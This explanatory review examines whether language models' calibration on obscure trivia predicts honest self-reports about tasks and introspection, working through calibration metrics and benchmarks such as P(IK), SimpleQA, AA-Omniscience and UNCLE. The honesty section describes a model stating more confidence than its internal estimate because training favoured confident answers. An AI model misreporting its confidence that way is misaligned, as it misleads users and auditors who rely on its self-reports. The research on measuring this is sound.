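# Does calibration on obscure facts predict honest self-reports about a model's own abilities?

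## What calibration measures and what it might predict

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The same idea applies to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers ask a model many questions, record its confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with how often the answers are correct.

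Short factual questions suit calibration tests because a checker can mark them quickly, and obscure ones suit them best because the model will also get a fair share wrong. But people now want other self-reports from models. A programmer would like to know whether a model will finish a day's work before handing it over, and an auditor would like to know whether to trust a model's account of what it did. If calibration on obscure facts predicted the reliability of these reports, it would be an easy way to assess them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. It raises the question of whether a model's various self-assessments depend on one general mechanism or several separate ones, which no study known to Liu, Gani and colleagues had tested.

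### Measuring confidence

A calibration study needs two numbers for each question: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a mark $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mark is usually easy to assign. The confidence can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, from a figure or phrase it states (verbalised confidence), or from behaviour such as hedging or abstention (declining to answer). In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn against treating these measures as interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated word probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, and users see only the statements.

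Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of calibration. It sorts the answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in a band that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence. A perfect score is zero.

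Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often you win. Ties get half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so that

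$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

where $p^+$ is the confidence on the right answer and $p^-$ the confidence on the wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and mark. Lower is better, and the score responds to calibration and discrimination together:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

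These measures can give very different results. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer, while Model B assigns 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 60 right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | 60% | 85% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0.31 |
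| ECE (ten equal bands) | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

A model's ECE doesn't determine how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or vice versa. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out its errors. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and Model A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 2,400. Its ECE is poor because its confidence is 5 points too low on the 60 right answers and 85 points too high on the 40 wrong ones (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37).

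Model B's fault is easier to correct. Replacing its 95% with 100% and its 85% with 0% would eliminate the calibration error. This rescaling wouldn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. No rescaling helps Model A, because its confidences don't rank its answers. The difference matters when a user wants to discard doubtful answers. A user who keeps only Model B's answers above 90% keeps all 60 right ones and no wrong ones. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tried something similar with small open models, ranking their answers to trivia questions by the model's word probabilities. Keeping the more confident half raised the accuracy of one model, Llama-3-Base, from 47.8% to 74.0%.

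ECE depends on how confidence levels are grouped into bands. With five equal bands instead of ten, 85% and 95% fall into the same band, where mean confidence is 91% and accuracy is 60%. Model B's ECE then drops to 0.31, even though its answers haven't changed. That figure equals its overconfidence, which is its mean stated confidence minus its success rate.

The Brier score has a subtler problem: it ranks Model A ahead of Model B. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, split the score into a calibration term and a refinement term. Write $a(c)$ for the share of answers that are right among those given with confidence $c$:

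$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c)-c)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)(1-a(c))\bigr]$$

Model A's Brier score of 0.24 comes entirely from the refinement term (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). Model B's 0.29 comes entirely from the calibration term, so two models with similar Brier scores can have opposite faults.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) plots the confidence of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions. The model was overconfident, but its confidence still helped distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones (AUROC 0.778).

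### What a model can report on

The simplest self-report is about a single fact, such as the year a minor treaty was signed. The model makes one claim and gives one confidence level, and the claim is graded once.

Calibration is harder to measure on long answers. A model that writes a biography makes dozens of separate claims, some of them guesses, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which ones. Researchers have to split the text into claims, grade each one for correctness, and find a confidence for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard this problem as unsolved because neither "confidence" nor "correctness" has an agreed definition for open-ended text.

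A model can also estimate its chance of success at a task, such as repairing a program so that it passes a set of tests, either before starting (in-advance confidence) or after finishing (after-the-fact confidence). Forecasting a task differs from repeatedly recalling facts because small errors compound. If a task has 20 independent steps that must all go right, a model that puts its reliability at 98% per step should expect to finish 67% of the time. If its true reliability is 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. The model is overconfident by 31 points on the whole task, although a calibration test on trivia would hardly register its three points of overconfidence per step.

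Last, a model can give introspective reports, which describe what it would do in some situation, what it has just done, or what is going on inside it. Steyvers and Peters tie introspection to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks. Claims about internal states are harder to mark than answers about, say, the date of a treaty, because the grader needs some independent way of looking inside the model and can't just consult a reference book.

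These abilities might plausibly go together, since each requires the model to estimate its own reliability or describe its own workings. But it is equally plausible that a model would be good at one and not another, because its confidence in a fact could depend on how readily it produces the answer, and it has no comparable signal for a task it hasn't started.

### Honesty and accuracy

Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its results. Honesty means reporting what one believes, so it depends on whether stated confidence matches the model's internal estimate. Suppose a model says it has a 90% chance of fixing a bug and its internal estimate is also 90%, but it fixes only half of such bugs. It is wrong about its ability, but it is not lying. Suppose instead that its internal estimate is 50%, which is correct, but it says 90% because its training favoured confident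 answers. The model then misreports an accurate estimate. If the next batch of bugs proved easier than it estimated and it fixed 90% of them, its statements would look perfectly calibrated but still not match its internal estimate.

A misstatement of this kind is not necessarily a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as also requiring an intent that the listener believe the false statement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes calibration in its published honesty standard for them and asks that Claude not convey more or less confidence than it has. The standard applies only to sincere assertions, so false statements in performances such as role-play do not violate it. A model can meet the standard and still be badly overconfident, as long as it has the confidence it conveys.

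All this assumes that someone can find out what a model believes, and often nobody can. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence in much the same way, but notes that honesty has no working definition where researchers can't tell what the model believes.

One workaround is to ask the same question many times. If the answers contradict each other, the model's internal confidence is low, whatever its tone. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses this to define faithful uncertainty, in which the decisiveness of each assertion matches the internal confidence behind it. A score of 0.5 means that tone is unrelated to internal confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording is only a weak guide to their internal confidence. The measure does not show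 whether the mismatch comes from intent, habit or a lack of access to that confidence. It also treats consistency as belief, which is debatable because a model can repeat a mistake very consistently.

### Three senses of "predict"

The claim that calibration on facts predicts other self-reports can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

"Predict" can mean that, across models, those that are well calibrated on obscure facts also score well on tasks or introspection. Testing this requires applying the same measures to many models. Such a correlation would help a buyer choose between systems even if nobody understood its cause.

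"Predict" can mean that training a model to state its confidence about facts more accurately also improves its other self-reports. Researchers test this by measuring those self-reports before and after training. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) is a useful example because it reports separate results for the training domain, new domains and a new kind of confidence task. These results can differ widely. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, one discrimination score rose from 0.57 to 0.72 after training on the same benchmark, but only to 0.59 after training on school mathematics.

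A transfer test has to report discrimination as well as ECE, because a uniform drop in confidence can lower ECE and look like transferred self-knowledge. For example, a model might give 95% confidence on every factual question and coding task, but get 60% of the questions and 30% of the tasks right. If training lowers its confidence to 60% on everything, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0 on the questions and from 0.65 to 0.30 on the tasks. Its AUROC, which measures discrimination, stays at 0.5 on both because its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails.

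The remaining sense is that both kinds of report draw on the same signal inside the network. The standard tool for finding such a signal is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a model's forecasts of news events would prove right, and the probes' confidence was substantially better calibrated than the confidence the model stated. So a model can contain a usable signal that its stated confidence does not fully reflect. To test whether facts and tasks share such a signal, a researcher would train a probe on facts and apply it unchanged to tasks. Even if the probe worked on both, this would not show that the model uses the signal, because a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's stated confidence. To show that, the researcher would need to alter the signal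 and see whether both kinds of stated confidence change.

None of these senses guarantees the others. Two abilities may correlate only because developers who train for one also train for the other. A shared signal may produce no correlation if some models have learned to express that signal about facts but not about tasks.

Correlation is the easiest of the three to measure and the easiest to misread, because better models tend to be better at nearly everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Suppose, then, that calibration on facts correlates 0.8 with general capability and calibration on tasks does too. Even with nothing else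 connecting them, the two will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. The remedy is to remove the part that capability explains. With $x$ and $y$ for the two self-report scores and $g$ for capability, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

An observed correlation of 0.64 becomes zero, and an observed 0.80 becomes 0.44. The remaining 0.44 would be evidence of a further link, but not yet of self-knowledge, because it could also come from a shared estimate of what is hard for language models in general.

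A calibration measure can partly measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues found that Brier scores across chat models correlated 95.5% with accuracy on a broad exam benchmark, while root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of ECE, correlated only 20.1%. A study that compared Brier scores on facts with Brier scores on tasks would therefore largely be comparing accuracy with accuracy. ECE is less affected by accuracy, but not independent of it. If a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer, raising its accuracy from 60% to 90% lowers its ECE from 0.35 to 0.05, even though it is no better at identifying which answers are wrong.

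However, capability does not explain every difference between models on these measures. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on 15 abilities, including calibration and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. More advanced models tended to get a higher combined score, and most of the abilities rose with that score. Two tended to fall as it rose: listing the conditions the model had used to solve a problem, and giving stable answers to questions about itself. Neither of these is calibration, so Cacioli's comparison of four small models is more relevant. The models ranked differently by how informative their confidence was than by accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on one set of trivia questions and zero on another.

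Four models is a very small sample, since two rankings of four models will line up perfectly by chance once in 24 times. Cacioli reported a perfect inverse relationship in earlier versions of the paper. It disappeared after a check of the automatic marking, which had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, largely because that model often put them inside longer sentences.

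## Confidence on obscure facts: the 2022 Anthropic study, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

### Predicting success before and after answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. One of their measures, P(True), is a form of after-the-fact confidence. After the model answers a question, a new prompt shows it the answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

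Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With 20 worked examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that the models could already separate many right answers from wrong ones but assigned them poorly scaled probabilities. Showing a model five of its own answers to the same question also helped, especially when the answers were short. It helped less with programs and worked mathematics, perhaps because five programs are harder to compare than five names.

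P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a form of in-advance confidence. It is the estimated chance that the model will answer a question correctly, before it has proposed any answer. Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to produce this estimate. They sampled 30 answers to each question from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and used the fraction that were right as the target for that question. They added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to make that output match the target. P(IK) is read from this output, and the model doesn't state it in words.

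On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Kadavath and colleagues then applied the trivia-trained version to other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. They trained neither version on the school mathematics problems.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
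|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over better than calibration, at least on arithmetic. The trivia-trained version ranked arithmetic problems very well by how likely it was to solve them, but its Brier score (lower is better) was more than four times that of the version with arithmetic training. The trivia-trained version did worst on story completion, which asks for the last word of a passage. Its confidence scores were uniformly low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 a model would get by saying 50% every time.

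The Python result is the most direct evidence on whether confidence about facts predicts confidence about tasks. The version trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.687, which is better than chance but well below the 0.881 of the version trained on code, and each problem required only a single function. But transfer improved with model size, so the 2022 figures aren't an upper limit for today's much larger models.

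P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although training had never included such articles. Hints towards solving a maths problem raised P(IK) too. Misleading hints also raised it, but less than good ones did.

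A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for language models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, and looked at trivia questions that only one model got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions only it got right and 41% on questions only Model B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on Model A's. Each model's confidence therefore partly reflected what that model itself knew, but the difference in averages was only five to seven points.

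In a second experiment, which gave an even weaker result, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's. Model B predicted its own successes better than Model A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846). But both models predicted Model A's successes equally well (0.863), so Model A had no measurable privileged access to what it knew.

Most of this work used models that had not been trained as chat assistants. In a brief test, chat-trained models looked very poorly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three different sets of questions. Chat training therefore seems to have distorted the scale of the models' confidence more than its content.

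### Stated confidence and repeated answers

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test of chat models that also examines the confidence they state in words. The test has 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to video games, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. Two people had to reach the same answer independently before OpenAI accepted a question. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000 questions and agreed with the first two 94.4% of the time. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the dataset is faulty.

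OpenAI used the questions for two calibration tests. One asked each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but all four models were consistently overconfident. The larger models were better calibrated. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, beat o1-mini.

In the other test, OpenAI asked a model the same question 100 times, without asking for its confidence, and counted how often each answer came back. If a model is well calibrated in this sense, an answer that comes back 60 times in 100 has about a 60% chance of being right. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two roughly matched. How often the model repeated an answer was therefore a better estimate of its reliability than the percentage it stated, but a user who asks only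 once gets only the percentage.

OpenAI's choice of questions probably makes stated confidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions. OpenAI included most questions only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had given a false answer to them, so the set is full of GPT-4o's known errors, and almost any confidence GPT-4o states will look too high. The frequency test can make a consistent model look less consistent, because it groups answers by matching their text and can count "Washington" and "George Washington" as two answers.

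### Letting the model decline

SimpleQA also records when a model declines to answer, which o1-preview and o1-mini did more often than the GPT-4o models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark around the choice between answering and declining (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The model has no search tools and is instructed to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

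A second model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses with each mark, in that order, the three main scores are:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

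$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

AA-Omniscience defines a hallucination as a wrong answer where the model should have admitted that it didn't know. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. The index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and doesn't change when the model abstains. It ranges from −100 to 100.

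In November 2025, only three of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly, which gave it an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the highest index, 4.8, because it abstained more. Jackson and colleagues found that general capability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

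The leading models now score far higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score, as the index is now called, of 67. Artificial Analysis replaced the original set with this version in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, though most models score lower on the new one.

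### Knowledge and awareness of its limits

Fable 5.2's 79% accuracy and Net Score of 67 imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong and the remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Compare an invented model that gets 40% right and 5% wrong and abstains on 55%:

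| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 40% |
| Wrong | about 12% | 5% |
| Abstained or partially right | about 9% | 55% |
| Net Score | 67 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 8% |
| Right answers as a share of right and wrong | about 87% | 89% |

Fable 5.2 answers almost twice as many questions correctly as the invented model, and its Net Score is almost twice as high. But when it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, while the invented model does so one time in twelve. Accuracy measures knowledge, and the Net Score mostly tracks accuracy when a model answers most questions correctly. The hallucination rate is the score that reflects how well a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

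The Net Score can also hide a change in hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The additional right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the Net Score stayed the same.

A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated, though. About 87% of the answers Fable 5.2 gave were right, so if it had put 87% confidence on each one, it would have been perfectly calibrated with the same hallucination rate of 57%. AA-Omniscience can't be used to check this because it doesn't collect confidence percentages. It records only whether the model answered, which depends on how sure the model has to be before it answers. The scoring favours a low threshold. A right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses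 one, so a guess gains points on average whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell which questions it would get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. A model can reach such a rate by refusing most questions. For example, a model that would get half the questions right if it tried them all, but abstains on 90% of them at random, would get 5% right and 5% wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 5/95, or about 5%, even though its abstentions didn't depend on whether it would have been right.

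A model shows awareness of what it knows by which questions it declines. The invented model in the table got 89% of its attempts right. If a tester made it answer the questions it had declined, a score of only 20% would show that it had chosen well which ones to decline, while a score of 89% would show that it had merely been cautious. AA-Omniscience doesn't include this comparison because it puts each question to a model only once.

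The best available evidence is a low hallucination rate in a model that also knows a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at its medium reasoning setting, so it gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all the questions. If its high setting is any guide, it didn't achieve this by refusing nearly everything. The high setting ranked first on the benchmark in late October, before the release of Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon is probably much better than Fable 5.2 at declining to answer when it doesn't know, although Fable 5.2 knows more.

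These scores may not reflect a model's general self-knowledge, for two reasons. The first is that developers have an incentive to train for this skill. The hallucination rate makes up 5% of the overall score Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, so cutting the rate from 57% to 4% would raise a model's score by 2.65 points. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the rise in that model's overall score to fewer hallucinations. A model could learn to decline obscure questions without getting better at judging whether it can complete a task.

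Fable's results can also mix the behaviour of more than one model. Anthropic passes some requests that trigger safety filters to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. The leading Fable 5.2 result also comes from a setup with this fallback, so some of its answers and abstentions may come from a different model.

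### Recognising a name

A model might judge whether it knows a fact by checking whether it recognises the person, place or thing in the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites studies that identified circuits (groups of connected parts inside a network) that help models tell known entities from unknown ones.

A model could use separate mechanisms to recognise a name and to retrieve facts about the person. If asked for the birthplace of a minor medieval bishop whose name is unfamiliar, it could decline without searching for the answer. This arrangement would fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. If asked who examined a famous chemist's doctoral thesis, the model might recognise the chemist and give a confident wrong answer.

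A mechanism like this could produce excellent results on obscure facts and still be useless for judging a coding task. For example, every term is familiar in a request to stop a Python web application from losing data when two people save at once. But success depends on finding the faulty code and changing it without breaking anything else, and the wording of the request is little evidence of whether the model can do that. The signal could also mislead in the other direction, since a program the model has never heard of may need only a one-line repair.

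But name recognition can't be the whole explanation. Arithmetic problems contain no people or places to recognise, yet Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained P(IK) ranked them with an AUROC of 0.928. It must have used some other cue, perhaps the size of the numbers. That cue helped much less with Python functions, where the AUROC was 0.687.

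## The same facts in short and long answers: UNCLE and SLAQ

Each question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience tests one fact, but people more often ask for a biography or an overview. Researchers have to test the same facts in short and long answers to find out whether a model handles them differently. Otherwise the long answers might score worse only because their facts are harder, or better only because the model selected which facts to include.

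### Flagging doubtful facts

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind. It covers about 4,000 subjects from Wikidata, a public database, in five domains: people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each subject has one long question that lists the facts to cover. For *The Godfather*, these include the director, cast, release date and running time. Each fact also has its own short question, and there are more than 20,000 short questions in all.

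Yang and colleagues then worked out what each model knew. They asked the model each short question five times, with settings that let its answers vary, and counted a fact as known if at least one answer was right. This rule is generous, because a model with only a 20% chance of getting a fact right on each try would be counted as knowing it 67% of the time.

Finally, each model answered the short and long questions once, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. GPT-4o marked every fact as right, wrong or flagged as uncertain. A flag is either there or not, so Yang and colleagues couldn't use ECE or AUROC. Their main summary score is expression accuracy. If a model knows $K$ of the facts and doesn't know $U$ of them, then

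$$\text{Expression accuracy} = \frac{K_{\text{right}} + U_{\text{flagged}}}{K + U}$$

where $K_{\text{right}}$ is the number of known facts the model states correctly and $U_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of unknown facts it flags. Four of the ten models scored as follows:

| | Unknown facts flagged, short / long | Known facts stated correctly, short / long | Expression accuracy, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
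| GPT-4 | 3.1% / 6.0% | 95.1% / 87.2% | 81.1% / 74.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8% / 1.0% | 97.4% / 96.1% | 84.7% / 72.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.9% / 0.8% | 92.5% / 85.4% | 71.4% / 65.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.8% / 2.8% | 92.2% / 84.7% | 64.5% / 58.8% |

All ten models flagged fewer than 10% of the facts they didn't know, in both short and long answers. GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 6.0%. When a model had failed to produce a fact in five attempts, it almost always still gave an answer without hedging.

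Expression accuracy was lower in long answers for every model. GPT-4's fell by six points, entirely because it stated fewer known facts correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by almost 13 points, but the small changes in its other two scores account for less than two of those points. The rest of the drop is possible only if 87% of the facts counted as known in the short test and 75% in the long one. The two tests were supposed to cover the same facts, and GPT-4's scores imply that 85% counted as known in both. For Claude, either the tests covered different facts or one of the published scores is wrong.

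These results allow a rough test of whether short answers predict long ones across models. The ten models rank in almost the same order by expression accuracy in short and long answers (a rank correlation of 0.99). But expression accuracy mostly reflects how many facts a model knows, because the models flagged so few of the facts they didn't know. When the models are ranked by the share of unknown facts they flagged, the correlation drops to 0.52. With ten models, a correlation that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

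It is also unclear whether models hedge the same fact more or less in a long answer than in a short one. Yang and colleagues write that many facts are certain in short answers and uncertain in long ones, but the labels on their chart show the opposite. The flagging rates suggest less hedging in long answers, at least before any special training, since eight of the ten models flagged a smaller share of unknown facts there.

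### Training on one length and testing on the other

Yang and colleagues also trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to express uncertainty. They trained one version of each model only on short answers and another only on long ones, using the same number of examples. They first trained each version to imitate good answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse ones. None of the training examples came from UNCLE.

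To see whether the training improved discrimination, it helps to compare how often a model flagged facts it didn't know with how often it flagged facts it did know. Yang and colleagues report the rate for unknown facts, and the rate for known facts follows from their other scores. For Llama 3, the two rates were:

| Training | Short answers: unknown / known facts flagged | Long answers: unknown / known facts flagged |
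|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 2% | 1% / 1% |
| Short answers only | 39% / 14% | 13% / 9% |
| Long answers only | 71% / 37% | 41% / 17% |

Before training, the few flags Llama 3 gave were no better than random. Short-answer training taught it to separate known from unknown facts in short answers, but hardly at all in long ones. Long-answer training worked in both settings, and gave slightly higher expression accuracy on short answers than short-answer training did (65.0% against 63.7%). But it also made the model much more cautious, and the share of known facts that Llama 3 stated correctly in short answers fell from 89% to 61%.

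Mistral showed the same asymmetry. Long-answer training raised its expression accuracy on short answers from 53.8% to 60.8%, while short-answer training barely changed its expression accuracy on long answers (46.9% before and 47.0% after). Yang and colleagues suggest that learning to handle several uncertain facts at once makes it easier to handle a single one.

They also report that, after short-answer training, Llama 3 expressed uncertainty about 43.5% of the facts in its long answers and Mistral about only 0.6%. Their other scores don't support this gap and imply that each model flagged roughly a tenth of the facts as uncertain. The models also flagged similar shares of the facts they didn't know, 13.4% for Llama 3 and 10.8% for Mistral. The evidence that short-answer training doesn't carry over to long answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models differ.

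*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned caution from short questions and then refused about 20% to 30% of requests on a biography benchmark instead of making unsupported claims. This seems to contradict the asymmetry, but refusing a whole biography takes one decision, much like declining a short question. UNCLE tests a different skill, because a model must answer most of a question and flag the parts it doesn't know. The paper's models also made fewer claims per answer after training, which may explain some of their gain in accuracy.

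Few other studies address the question, partly because most earlier calibration training used one confidence score for the whole response, as *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) points out. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models to follow each sentence of a long answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The reward depended on how closely that score matched a fact-checking model's rating of the sentence, and it penalized confident errors most. On biographies, which the training had not included, a version of ECE fell from 0.24 to between 0.04 and 0.07 for Llama 3 8B, and the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.01 to about 0.65.

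Zhang and colleagues then tested the same Llama 3 models on short trivia questions:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| LoVeC, two reinforcement-learning versions | 0.69 and 0.71 | 0.06 and 0.07 |
| Another method, trained on trivia | 0.86 | 0.02 |

The transfer was partial. Reinforcement learning on long answers gave better discrimination on short ones than P(True), but much worse than training on trivia. The trivia-trained model had seen 174,000 examples and LoVeC only about 5,600, so answer length doesn't explain the whole gap. The imitation-only version had as low an ECE as the trivia-trained model, but its confidence was barely better than chance at picking out wrong answers.

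LoVeC supports UNCLE's finding that training on long answers helps with short ones. It doesn't test the other half of UNCLE's result, because Zhang and colleagues did not try the trivia-trained model on long answers.

### Accuracy over the course of an answer

A model's confidence may not carry over from short answers to long ones because its knowledge doesn't carry over either. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measures how often a model gets the same fact right in both short and long answers. Its benchmark, SLAQ, measures accuracy, not confidence, and covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, a model answers five short questions separately and one long question that combines them.

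Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested 16 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The short and long answers were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of facts. If a model got 45% of facts right in short answers and 40% in long ones, with no connection between the two, the answers would still agree in this way 51% of the time by chance. In every model, both answers were wrong more often than both were right. When only one was right, it was usually the short answer.

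Accuracy in the long answers also fell with each fact requested, from 51.3% for the first to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of this fall may be due to the order of the questions rather than answer length, because OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them from the Wikipedia articles and may have tended to ask about the best-known facts first. A cleaner test would compare accuracy at each position in the long answer with accuracy on the same facts asked alone. Length probably does reduce accuracy somewhat, though, because 14 of the 16 models were more accurate on the short questions overall.

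Right and wrong answers came in runs. The next answer was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lead to further errors.

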